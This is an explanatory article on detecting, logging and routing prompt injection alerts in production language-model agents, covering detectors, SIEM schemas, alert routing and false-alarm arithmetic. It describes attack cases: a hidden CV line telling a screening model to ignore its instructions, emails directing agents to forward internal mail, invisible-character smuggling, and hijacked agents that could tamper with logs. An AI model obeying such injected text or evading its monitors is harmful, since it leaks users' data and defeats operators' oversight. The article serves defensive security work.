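# Security monitoring and alert prioritisation for prompt injection in production language model systems

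## Prompt injection, detectors and the security operations centre

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker supplies text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator (the organisation running the software) or its user. The term dates from 2022. Organisations have since given models access to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, so a model that follows the wrong instructions can now leak files or move money as well as produce embarrassing text. Many operators run detectors, components that flag possible injections. The flags usually go to the team that already deals with malware and stolen passwords, which has to decide which of them matter.

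### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a financial assistant to discard its safety guidelines, consider itself in debug mode and print the last ten credit card numbers it processed.

In an indirect injection, the attack arrives in material that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of another program. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. Without any access to the software, a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

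Direct and indirect injections look quite different to an investigator, because the account behind a direct injection normally belongs to the attacker, while the account behind an indirect one belongs to the victim. The victim may only have asked for a summary, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such an attack may need no user input at all. An indirect attack can also reach many victims at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an email containing hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them.

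### Instructions and data in one stream

In SQL injection, a similar attack known since the 1990s, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the site passes them to its database. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the data separately and the database engine never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer nothing equivalent. The software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the CV into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it.

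Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the operator, the user or a tool, and train the model to give each source different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the labels affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation, where changing the labels made little difference to how it classified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. It gave these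 passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but when they reworded injected text in a separate test, keeping its argument but removing its telltale style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

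*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible where instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation. The proof does not rule out making successful attacks rare, and it does not cover models built differently. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests a different design and reports that two small models trained with the system prompt, user input and reply in separate streams resisted injection better than versions trained on the same data in a single stream. Even full separation would probably leave a gap, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because hostile data can corrupt what an agent does without giving it any instruction. An invoice with the wrong account number, for example, could lead an agent to pay the wrong account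 even though it contains no command.

Operators of current systems have to accept some risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. David C's advice, which includes monitoring, is to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges, and to limit the damage it can do.

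### One run of an agent

An agent is a language model system that takes actions through tools as well as writing text. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first input to the last action or reply. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the email notes from a meeting and send them to the user's boss. A run on that task might go like this.

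1. The user makes the request. The software places it after the operator's standing instructions.
2. The software retrieves the meeting notes and adds their text to the same stream. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it comes in here.
3. The model decides what to do, which in practice means that it writes some reasoning and then an action.
4. The action takes the form of a tool call, a request to a program outside the model. In this case the request is to send a certain text to a certain address. Ordinary code can still stop it.
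5. The mail program sends the message or refuses, and its result joins the stream. A result can carry an injection too.
6. The model replies to the user that the summary is on its way.

Zhang and colleagues divide a similar workflow into eight stages, and real agents repeat the middle stages many times. Wang and colleagues describe the state of a run as the user's task plus a list that grows by one entry at every step. Entry $i$ holds the outside content that came in, $C_i$, the model's written reasoning, and the action it took, $a_i$. Entries are never removed, so text that entered in $C_1$ can still influence $a_{40}$, and the action that looks wrong may be far from the text that caused it in the record.

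Investigators want to know the provenance of each piece of content, meaning its recorded origin and the path it took to the model. They also want to find the entry point, where malicious content first entered the system. For each action, they need the action status: attempted, blocked, failed, executed or unknown. All of this has to come from the audit log, the lasting record of inputs, decisions and actions that can be used to reconstruct a run.

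### What each detector sees

Pattern rules are the simplest detectors. They search text for known attack phrases, or for characters that imitate the software's separators. Some check the form of the text instead of its wording. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging a tool result that has a sentence in a true-or-false field. An analyst can see at once why a rule fired. The weakness of pattern rules is that attackers have endless ways to rephrase, as David C points out.

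A classifier, often a small language model trained on examples, scores a passage by its apparent intent. It is less affected by rewording but can perform much worse on long text. When Wang and colleagues hid one type of instruction in long government reports, it succeeded 86% of the time both with a classifier called PromptGuard in place and with no defence.

A monitoring model has more context because it reads the task, the outside content and the agent's proposed action. AgentWatcher, built by Wang and colleagues, first estimates which few passages led to the action, using the weights that link a model's output to parts of its input. A second language model then judges those passages against written rules. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents with tools, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. One suggested rule treats instructions in an email from Alice as harmless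 if the task is to read that email. This rule prevents many false alarms, but it also exempts any attack that Alice sends.

Anomaly checks on tool calls compare the system's behaviour with what is normal for it, regardless of wording. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists unusual sequences of calls, odd volumes of searches, and a burst of refusals followed by a request that goes through. Such checks can catch an attack with new wording, but they will tend to miss one that stays within the usual pattern, such as an instruction to include a phishing advertisement in a message to the expected recipient.

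Operators combine these detectors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default runs one detector on tool results before the model acts on them and another on outgoing tool calls. Anthropic presents this as two barriers that an attacker must defeat separately. For an analyst, a flag on incoming text means that something suspicious reached the system, while a flag on an outgoing call means that the agent was about to act.

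### From detection event to incident

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles alerts. Its central tool is the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects events from sources such as login servers, firewalls and mail gateways, and lets analysts search and correlate them. For example, an analyst can use it to spot an unfamiliar address that appears in both a firewall record and a failed login.

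When a detector flags something, it emits a detection event, a structured record of what it flagged and in which run. Many events need no human review. An alert is a detection event, or a group of them, that the SOC asks someone to review. A case is a set of related alerts that analysts investigate together. It becomes an incident when they confirm harm or unauthorised action, or judge it likely enough to need a formal response. Suppose the email with the hidden forwarding request reaches a thousand inboxes and a classifier flags every copy. The classifier emits a thousand detection events, but they form one alert if the software groups them by message. An analyst who finds a second alert, about agents mailing an unfamiliar address, combines the two into a case. If the mail log then shows that three agents forwarded internal messages, the case becomes an incident.

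Meghnagi and colleagues similarly define an AI security incident as an event in which AI-specific methods have compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, or of the data and tools it can reach. However, they list "a prompt injection" as an example without specifying that it must succeed. An organisation that uses the list without the definition will declare a great many incidents, because it will count failed attempts.

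Zhang and colleagues are more convincing on why a SOC can miss real prompt injections. When an attacker talks a customer chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the exchange appears in network logs as an ordinary request with status code 200 (success). The attack involves no malware or stolen password, so a SIEM fed only by the traditional sources has nothing to correlate. This is the core of their case for monitoring the whole application.

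### A flag and a successful attack

A flag shows that some text or behaviour looked suspicious, but not that the model obeyed. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which their monitor flags a message telling the agent to send money to a stranger's account before doing anything else. The flag is correct because the message contains the instruction, but the agent responded with a harmless tool call about a date.

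Many of the injections that detectors flag in the wild will be experiments or pranks. Google searched the public web for known injection patterns and found sites with commands that would try to delete every file on the machine of a visitor using an AI assistant. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as judging that attack unlikely to succeed and attributing most of what they found to individuals running experiments or pranks. Monitoring is still worthwhile because they also saw a 32% relative rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

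How often a genuine attack works depends heavily on the model. Anthropic reports results on a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked across several models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. At the single-attempt rate, a detector that caught every attack would raise about a thousand correct flags for each success. Against most models from other developers, attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 24% to 53% of the time, so the same flag is much more worrying on those models.

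Fixed collections of attacks, however, make defences look stronger than they are. Against a stronger automated attacker, trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test, 56.87% of attempts succeeded without injection detectors and 12.80% with them. Anthropic traces the successes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when a separate safety filter diverts a request, so the model named on a product does not reliably indicate the risk. The company does not report how many of the remaining successes the detectors had flagged, so 12.80% is the upper limit on the share of attempts that succeeded without an alert when detectors were on. The test also gave the attacker far more help than most real attackers get.

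Some injections succeed without raising an alert, so an empty alert queue is weak evidence of safety. The usual measures of a detector do not show whether attacks succeeded either, because they count injections whether or not the model obeyed. Recall is the share of real injections that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain an injection, and it depends on the base rate, which is the share of all runs that contain one. A detector can have perfect precision even if every attack it flags failed.

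### An invented retailer

A hypothetical retailer has an agent that reads customer email. The agent has tools to search orders, issue refunds and send email, and it runs 100,000 times a day. Nearly all the messages are ordinary ones about late parcels, wrong sizes and refunds. They are full of instructions, many of which the agent is meant to act on.

One email hides a different kind of instruction, which tells the agent to send a customer's order history to an address outside the company. To comply, the agent would have to search orders and send mail, both of which it does all day.

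## Turning detections into events and sending them to the right team

When a detector flags the email with the hidden instruction, the retailer has to get the right facts to someone who can act on them. How well it does this depends on its earlier choices about how much to monitor, where to put the sensors, what each flag records and who receives it.

### Monitoring, or limits on what an agent can do

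Zhang and colleagues argue that operators should expect some attacks on language model applications to succeed, and should build their monitoring for incident response. They base their approach on endpoint detection and response, the established practice of watching laptops and servers for signs of attack and following a set procedure when one appears. Ordinary software faults usually have visible symptoms, but the only sign of a hijacked agent may be that its actions make no sense for the task. Zhang and colleagues want detection to be followed by automated analysis that ranks alerts by severity and traces each incident back through the workflow to its cause, so that the operator can disable a tool or roll back a model.

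The paper considers three alternatives to monitoring and finds each one insufficient alone. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system, covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Guardrails check individual inputs, outputs or sequences of actions, and can miss an attack spread over several stages. Training the model to behave safely will never work perfectly. These objections are reasonable, but the case for monitoring rests mostly on them. The paper does not implement the monitoring it describes or measure how many attacks it would catch. It also acknowledges that a legitimate complex instruction can look just like a malicious one, and that using a second model to interpret text slows the application down. To limit the delay, it proposes running fast, fixed checks on everything and using the second model only for risky or ambiguous cases.

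Others argue that effort should instead go into designs that limit what an injection can do even when the model obeys it. Wang and colleagues describe two such systems, CaMeL and DRIFT, which apply policies to an agent's actions. CaMeL's email policy requires that the recipients come from the user and that they all have permission to read the message and its attachments. CaMeL enforces its policies with ordinary code, while DRIFT uses a second model. If an attacker gets the model to try to send private data to a stranger, the system blocks the call.

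Wang and colleagues, who built a competing system, object that such policies miss attacks that leave the flow of data unchanged. The phishing advertisement would pass if it were in a message to the expected recipient. They also think the approach works poorly for open-ended tasks, such as writing paper reviews.

The two views lead to different kinds of monitoring. On Zhang and colleagues' view, the operator records content at every stage, runs detectors over it and has to deal with many uncertain flags. On the design view, the most important event is a refused tool call, which comes with the tool's name, the argument and the policy the call broke. Such an event is much easier to interpret than a detector's flag, although some refusals will be innocent, such as when a customer wants an invoice sent to her accountant. The operator still has to watch permitted actions and any changes to the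 policies.

The retailer should limit what its agent can do before relying on monitoring. A rule that the agent may send order details only to the address on the order takes little code and would stop the attack in the hidden instruction. It would not stop an instruction to refund a parcel that arrived safely, because refunding customers is part of the agent's job. Monitoring then only has to cover the attacks that the limits don't stop. A general office assistant has to rely more on monitoring, because nobody can list in advance everyone it may properly write to.

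### What to watch at each stage

Zhang and colleagues organise their monitoring around eight stages of a typical run.

1. The user submits a prompt.
2. The client, the program that coordinates the run, asks a tool service which tools are available. The authors assume that the service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.
3. The client sends the combined prompt to the model. The model may also draw on document stores or on memory from earlier runs, a side step that the authors label 3*.
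4. The model returns an intermediate response and a plan for tool calls.
5. The client carries out the calls and collects the results.
6. The client assembles the final prompt.
7. The model writes its final response.
8. The client delivers the response to the user.

The retailer has to know where in this sequence an email enters. If the software passes the email to the agent as its request, it enters at stage 1. If the agent uses a tool to fetch the email from a mailbox, it enters at stage 5, and a detector that runs only on user prompts won't process it.

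Zhang and colleagues supplement the usual pattern rules for user input with checks for invisible text. An attacker can put invisible characters between the letters of "steal" so that a person can still read the word but a filter searching for it finds nothing. Software can convert the input to standard characters and compare the result with the original, because a large difference suggests hidden characters. It can also count tokens per character, since a word broken up this way splits into many small tokens. Over a longer conversation, repeated near-copies of a refused request suggest that someone is searching for wording that works.

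Much of the useful information about a retrieved document is in its history. The paper proposes recording the document's identifier, search rank, source, author, how recent it is, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. An analyst can then find a document that keeps appearing in runs that went wrong, or one that someone edited just before the problems began. A document that ranks highly for many unrelated questions is also suspicious. In the paper's example, an agent summarises a page of product reviews containing hidden text that says the user has authorised a tip and the agent should call the payment tool.

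For tool outputs, they recommend that software test whether a result has the expected fields, data types and lengths, classify whether it contains data or instructions, and record where in the prompt it lands, because models are more likely to follow text near the end. The structural test works well for tools that return numbers and codes but does little for tools that return emails, which are free text of any length.

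A bigger problem is that the check for instructions would fire on a large share of harmless runs, because customers often write to the retailer to ask for refunds and replacements. Zhang and colleagues call commands in a tool result a high-signal indicator, but they assume that services return structured data. Position is also less informative in an agent that adds each new result to the end of the stream, because harmless results land there too.

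Other parts of their schema are more useful to the retailer. A check for unusual arguments in tool calls would catch a £900 refund from an agent that rarely pays out more than £60. Another check flags any run in which a user with few privileges causes the agent to make a call that needs many. They would also log every write to the agent's long-term memory, with its author and a hash of its contents, because a false "fact" that an attacker plants today can influence a run next month.

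### Sensors in the application, at the gateway and on the host

An operator can collect these signals in the application, at a gateway for model traffic, or on the host (the machine where the agent runs).

Application code handles each piece of content before it joins the stream, so it can record that one passage came from a customer's email and another from the order database. It also handles tool calls and their results, so application code is the best place to record provenance and action status.

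A compromised agent, meaning one whose model is following an attacker's instructions, normally cannot alter records written by the surrounding code. But it can write misleading reasoning, and it can omit actions if the developers rely on the model to report them. The risk is greater when the agent can run commands under the same account as the application, because it may then be able to edit the log or turn off logging.

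A gateway handles all requests from an organisation's applications to the models they use. Soto's *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head* lists what a gateway can record about each request, including the user, application, model, provider, region, token count, cost and the result of any safety check. A single gateway can cover many applications, including those whose developers added no logging.

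Soto writes that in a "properly instrumented" system the gateway can also capture retrievals, memory access, tool calls and downstream actions, but a basic gateway handles only requests to the model and its replies. A tool call appears there only as part of a model reply, and its result appears only if the application includes it in a later request. If the run ends right after the agent asks to send an email, the gateway may have no record of whether the email was sent. An agent that can run commands and has found a key to another model service can also bypass the gateway.

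A sensor on the host records program starts, file changes and new network connections. It is most useful for agents that act on the machine itself, such as programming agents. Microsoft offers a preview of this protection in its Defender security products and says it can block an agent's unsafe actions on the local machine. Zhang and colleagues would also monitor the host for tampering with the model itself, such as a debugger attaching to the model's process.

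The host is a poor place to monitor the retailer's agent. The agent issues refunds and sends emails through encrypted requests to other services, so the host sensor records a connection but very little about its purpose. A compromised agent could leak a customer's order history without starting a program or changing a file. If it has administrator rights on the machine, it could also stop the sensor.

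The retailer should start with the application's log and add records from its mail and payment services, which the agent has no permission to change. If the mail service sent a message during a run but the application's log doesn't show it, something is wrong with either the agent or the log. A gateway becomes more worthwhile as the number of agents grows. It also allows a similar check, because model requests that match no known run may come from an unmonitored agent.

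### The detection event

A detection event should contain enough information for an analyst to judge it without first searching other systems, whichever sensor produced it. The table lists the event's fields, with their values for the retailer's email.

| Field | What it holds | The retailer's event |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | A unique number for this event | 58213 |
| Time | When the detector fired and when the content arrived, in one time zone | 09:14:07 UTC on 17 November 2026; the email arrived at 09:13:52 |
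| Run and session | This execution, and the longer exchange it belongs to | Run 77120, email thread 3051 |
| User identity | The account for which the agent is working | None; incoming mail started the run |
| Agent identity | The agent's name, version and service account | Customer mail agent, version 14, account "mail-agent" |
| Content source | Where the flagged text came from | Hidden text in the body of message 8842; the sender's address matches no customer |
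| Detector and version | The component that raised the flag | Incoming text classifier, version 3.2 |
| Score | The detector's output and the threshold for a flag | 0.94, with a threshold of 0.80 |
| Rule matched | The rule that fired, if the detector uses rules | None; this classifier has no rules |
| Action status | Attempted, blocked, failed, executed or unknown | Unknown |
| Tools available | What the agent could have done in this run | Search orders, issue refunds, send email |
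| Pointer to full log | Where to find the surrounding record | Audit log, run 77120, entry 1 |

The action status is unknown because the classifier ran before the agent had done anything. Suppose nine seconds later the agent looks up the orders and asks to send them to the outside address. A check on outgoing calls then emits a second event with the same run number, the status "attempted", and the rule that was triggered, which covers recipients not on the order. The reply from the mail tool should change that status to blocked, failed or executed. If no reply arrives, the status should go back to unknown, since an analyst could take "attempted" to mean nothing happened.

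Each event needs separate fields for the user's identity and the source of the content. If there is only one field, developers will tend to fill it with the account the agent was using, and an analyst will mistake that account for the origin of the attack. For much the same reason, when one agent hands work to another, the event should identify both agents.

A score means little without the name of its detector, because 0.94 from one classifier may be a stronger sign of an attack than 0.94 from another. The detector's version helps explain sudden changes. If the number of flags doubles overnight, the team needs to know whether attacks increased or someone updated the classifier. Some detectors produce no score. Wang and colleagues' monitoring model, for example, gives a yes or no, a short explanation that may cite rules, and a copy of the instruction it found. An event from such a detector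 would have a rule but an empty score, so the software has to distinguish a detector that gives no score from a score that was lost.

The event should include the list of tools available during the run, which shows how much harm the run could have done. Developers add and remove tools, so an older list may be wrong.

The pointer keeps the event short and keeps customers' messages out of a system that many people can search, but the analyst has to open a second record. As a compromise, Microsoft lets the operator choose whether its alerts include the suspicious segments of prompts and responses.

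### How far the common standards cover these fields

If every team names these fields differently, the SIEM needs a separate translator for each application. Two open projects are trying to prevent this. OpenTelemetry defines common names for the data developers use to follow a request through their software, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines common formats for security logs. Neither defines a complete record for a suspected prompt injection.

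OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed quickly. Greptime (2026) calls version 1.37 the turning point. Earlier versions created a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced a flood of records that were hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced these events with three attributes, for system instructions, input messages and output messages. Later versions added tool definitions, details of tool calls, conventions for MCP, and a span for retrieval (a span is the timed record of one operation). In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August they still had the status "Development" and the new repository had no official release.

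There is no standard way to record a security detection. In May 2026, *OTEP*, a proposal by the contributor eeee2345, suggested five attributes: the rule, the ruleset with its version, a severity, the action taken and an identifier for linking related records. The contributor closed the proposal the day it opened, after a maintainer asked for the discussion to continue in the generative AI repository. The action attribute would record only the detector's decision, as allow, block, warn or ask. An allowed call may still fail, so the operator would need another field for the call's outcome.

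Until something better exists, a developer could record detections with OpenTelemetry's evaluation event, which was added in version 1.38. A detector could explain a flag in the attribute that evaluators use to explain their scores. But a SIEM search for evaluations would then return security flags mixed with routine answer-quality scores.

OCSF comes from the security side. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. A profile is a set of extra fields that can attach to several types of record. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, an independent rendering of the schema, shows that the AI profile adds a description of the model and a "message context" with roles and session information. It attaches to records of API calls, database activity and processes, but the rendering shows no link to the "finding" records that OCSF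 uses for detections. Details of the AI system and the detector therefore end up in separate records, which the operator has to link.

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* has worked examples of agent activity in this format. Its record of a tool call puts the tool's arguments, the model and the agent's reasoning in "unmapped", OCSF's block for data with no standard field. A SIEM can store that block, but a search written for the standard fields will not find its contents. The examples also put the agent in the field for the user who acted, and have no separate entry for the person it was serving, who is the likely victim of an indirect injection.

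| Field | OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | OCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Time, run and session | Yes | Yes |
| User and agent | Agent yes; user through more general attributes | Yes, but OWASP's examples enter only the agent |
| Content source | An identifier for the data source | No field in the AI profile |
| Detector, version and rule | Only in the May 2026 proposal | In finding records, apart from the AI profile |
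| Score | Through the evaluation event | In finding records |
| Action status | Partly, through errors and tool results | Partly, through a status and a response code |
| Tools available | Yes | No field in the AI profile |
| Pointer to full log | Through the trace identifier | Through a correlation identifier |

SIEM vendors also have their own formats. Microsoft publishes a schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM, with fields for the user, two agents, the session, the tool, the model and the agent's "thought process". The schema, at version 0.1.0, has no field for a detector, a score or the source of the content. For now, an operator should use the standard names where they exist, define the missing fields itself and record which version of each standard it used.

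### Suspects and victims

Users normally write direct injections themselves, so it makes sense to send these events to the abuse team, which deals with customers who break the rules and can warn them or close their accounts.

In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim but can look like the culprit. The agent works with the user's permissions, so the user's name may appear on every harmful tool call, and the leaked files are the user's own. A SOC that treats the account as hostile will lock out the victim and leave the poisoned page in place for the next person's agent to read. It is safer to first stop the run and find the source of the injected text before doing anything to the account.

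Direct and indirect attacks can be hard to tell apart in practice. An innocent user may paste in a prompt from a website without knowing it contains hidden instructions. Microsoft has an alert for ASCII smuggling, which hides instructions in invisible characters. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) lists three possible causes for this alert, which are a malicious user, an innocent user who pasted the text, and a connected knowledge source that added it. The advice is to review the user's access and check that their device and accounts are not compromised, which is sensible in all three cases. A dishonest user can also make a direct attack look indirect by planting a document and then asking the agent to summarise it.

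The retailer's email is another awkward case, because the sender is both making a request and supplying outside content. The sender is the suspect if they wrote the hidden text, but a victim if they are a customer who forwarded a fake delivery notice containing it. The content source field should therefore record which part of the message contained the instruction and whether that part was quoted from someone else.

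Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* makes a similar distinction for phishing links, with separate alerts for links from a user's prompt, the model's response and an agent's tool output, and another for links of unclear origin. Its jailbreak alerts cover direct prompt injection, and it associates ASCII smuggling with indirect injection, but it has no alert specifically for indirect injection in ordinary visible text. An alert for unusual tool calls might catch the effects of such an injection, but an operator that depends on indirect content should probably add its own detector.

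### Where each event goes

Every event needs a destination and an owner. Four destinations are enough for most operators: an immediate page, a ticket, a batch for review, and storage only. The owner is the team that can act on the problem, which is often not the SOC.

| What the events show | Destination | Owner | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged content, followed by an action that exposed data or moved money, or whose outcome is still unknown when the run ends | Page someone now | SOC | The agent asked to mail an order history to a stranger, and the mail tool never replied |
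| Flagged content, followed by a harmful action that a control blocked | Open a ticket | Application team | The mail tool refused the outside address |
| Malicious text in a document or database that other runs will read | Open a ticket | Data owner | Someone added an instruction to a help page about returns |
| Repeated direct attempts from one account, with no harmful action | Batch for review | Abuse team | A customer tried thirty ways of telling the agent to approve a refund |
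| Flagged content, followed only by normal actions | Batch for review | Application team | The agent ignored a hidden instruction and answered a question about sizes |
| A weak signal that no other event supports | Store only | SOC | A classifier scored a message just below its threshold |

The data owner is the person or team responsible for a collection of data, such as the help pages or the order database. They can remove a poisoned document and find out who was able to edit it, while a SOC analyst may not have access. Blocked actions go to the application team because the control worked and the alert can wait until morning, but a developer should still find out how the text came in and whether a small change would get it past the control.

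The table depends on the action status, so the routing software should wait for the run to finish before it either pages someone or adds the event to a batch. For the retailer, this may take a minute. Paging someone for every flag on incoming text would wake people for emails that the agent was about to ignore. The software should limit how long it waits for a long run, and it should immediately route any flagged call that could move money.

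Stored events still need an owner. A single weak signal doesn't need attention, but someone has to notice when the same sender produces four hundred.

### Sending events to existing SOC tools

Microsoft and Splunk have both built ways to bring these events into tools that a SOC already uses. In Microsoft's version, the product does most of the detection. Microsoft's injection filter, Prompt Shields, checks text before it reaches a model. Defender then produces one alert if the filter blocked an attempt and a different one if it only detected it, which gives the SOC part of the action status. Each alert has a default severity, and Microsoft says the evidence can include the prompt and response, details of the user and application, and traces of where retrieved data came from.

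For agents registered with its Agent 365 service, Microsoft describes near-real-time detection, which uses activity records to raise alerts shortly after something happens, and real-time protection, which inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses. Real-time protection can block an action before it executes and reports the block in an alert. How much protection an agent gets depends on the platform its developers used. Defender then combines related alerts from all of its products into what Microsoft calls an incident, which is closer to a case because the software groups the alerts before anyone has confirmed harm. Analysts can also search the agents' activity alongside other security data, but the operator must switch on a separate connector to get the most detailed records of agent actions.

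Splunk's version requires more work from the operator. Soto describes an add-on that takes logs from two gateway products, LiteLLM and Bifrost, and converts them to shared fields for the model, provider, tokens, cost, tool calls, retries and failures. The add-on also labels some patterns, such as errors, heavy token use and activity outside working hours. The SOC then writes or installs searches over this data. One example search looks for prompt injection and shows the prompt next to the model's response. Others can connect the user, the model request, the tool and the later action in one timeline.

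Microsoft's approach gets a SOC started sooner, provided the agents it monitors run on platforms Microsoft supports. Splunk's works with models from many providers, but it misses whatever the gateway misses, and attackers can evade a search over prompt text by rewording their prompts, as they can with any pattern rule. Both descriptions come from the vendors, and neither includes figures for how many real attacks the alerts caught or how much analyst time they took.

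### How events go astray

The simplest failure is to show injection alerts only in the AI team's dashboard. An analyst looking at a strange entry in the mail log then has no reason to open that dashboard, and the AI team sees the flagged email but can't access the mail log. The retailer should send every alert to the SOC's normal queue, keep the specialised dashboard for details, and link the two.

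Events also get lost between the sensor and the SIEM. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing the events that the client sends with those that the analytics system receives. They propose this as a defence against attackers who tamper with monitoring data, but it works equally well for ordinary faults. Suppose the retailer's application sends 412 events in an hour and the SIEM receives 397. If the application numbers its events in sequence, the team can identify the 15 missing events and resend them from a local copy. This check does not reveal a detector that has stopped working, because zero events sent will match zero received. To catch this failure, the retailer can send itself a harmless test injection every hour and raise an alarm if no event arrives.

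Searches can miss events that reach the SIEM if an attribute has been renamed or replaced. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry version 1.37 replaced the attribute for the AI system's name with one for the provider's name. A SIEM search that filters on the old attribute would keep running after the upgrade but find nothing. No error message would appear, so a team could mistake the lack of results for a lack of attacks. Teams should run their searches against sample events whenever they update the software that produces them.

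A sender that gets no confirmation will often resend an event, and the SIEM can use the event ID to discard the duplicate. But if two detectors flag the same email, the SIEM should keep both events and group them, because each is a separate piece of evidence.

The last failure is an alert that reaches the queue but has no owner. Zhang and colleagues call for triage and ranking after detection but do not say who should do either. It is easy to lose track of who owns an agent, because a team can build one in an afternoon and move on to other work. The retailer should not give an agent a service account until someone has entered the owning team in its register of applications, and the routing software should look up the owner there. If the entry is missing or out of date, the alert should go to the SOC. If nobody acknowledges a page within fifteen minutes, the software should call the next person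 on the list.

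## Estimating false alarms and missed attacks

The retailer's monitoring can fail if its detector raises more alerts than people can read, even if every event reaches the right team. The retailer can estimate the number of alerts in advance from the base rate of attacks and the detector's recall and false positive rate.

### From detector rates to precision

Suppose an agent runs $N$ times a day, with base rate $\pi$, and its detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. On average, the detector correctly flags $N\pi R$ runs and wrongly flags $N(1-\pi)F$. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels:

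$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

This is Bayes' rule for the probability that a flagged run contains an injection. When injections are rare, $1-\pi$ is close to 1, so precision depends mostly on how $F$ compares with $\pi$. If one run in a thousand contains an injection and a detector wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, only about half of the runs it flags will contain an injection, even if it catches every attack.

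People who see a high recall and a low false positive rate tend to forget how rare attacks are. Axelsson (2000) described this mistake in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on software that detects network break-ins. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, find the same effect in detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random hijacked run higher than a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. When 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4% at the same recall and false positive rate.

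### A detector tested on mostly malicious prompts

*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026) describes a detection system built for a SOC and gives enough counts to redo the calculation. The system's gateway handles requests to Phi-3 Mini Instruct, a small language model, and sends a record of each request to Elastic's SIEM. The record includes the session, timing, token count, sources of retrieved text and whether the model refused.

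The system has three layers. A keyword filter at the gateway catches obvious attacks. Four SIEM rules then check for patterns within a session or across sessions over 60 seconds.

| Rule | When it fires | Attacks it added to the keyword filter's catch |
|---|---|---|
| R1, keyword burst | A session contains more than three phrases such as "ignore instructions" | 28 |
| R2, refusal deviation | A session's refusal rate is more than two standard deviations from normal | 41 |
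| R3, token spike | The token count exceeds 1.5 times its recent median | 7 |
| R4, provenance anomaly | A high-risk source appears in more than two sessions | 5 |

The third layer is a one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it. Alshammari and Alsaleh trained it on 1,200 harmless interactions and no attacks. It scores each interaction using seven features, including the token count, the delay before the response, and the response's entropy (how unpredictable the text is). If a rule and the anomaly detector both flag an interaction, the system sends a high-severity alert to the security operations centre's live dashboard. Medium-severity alerts go to a daily review.

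The test used 900 malicious prompts, split equally among five kinds of attack, and 200 harmless ones from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The full system caught 729 of the attacks, a recall of 0.810. It also flagged 22 harmless prompts, so its precision was 729 out of 751, or 0.971.

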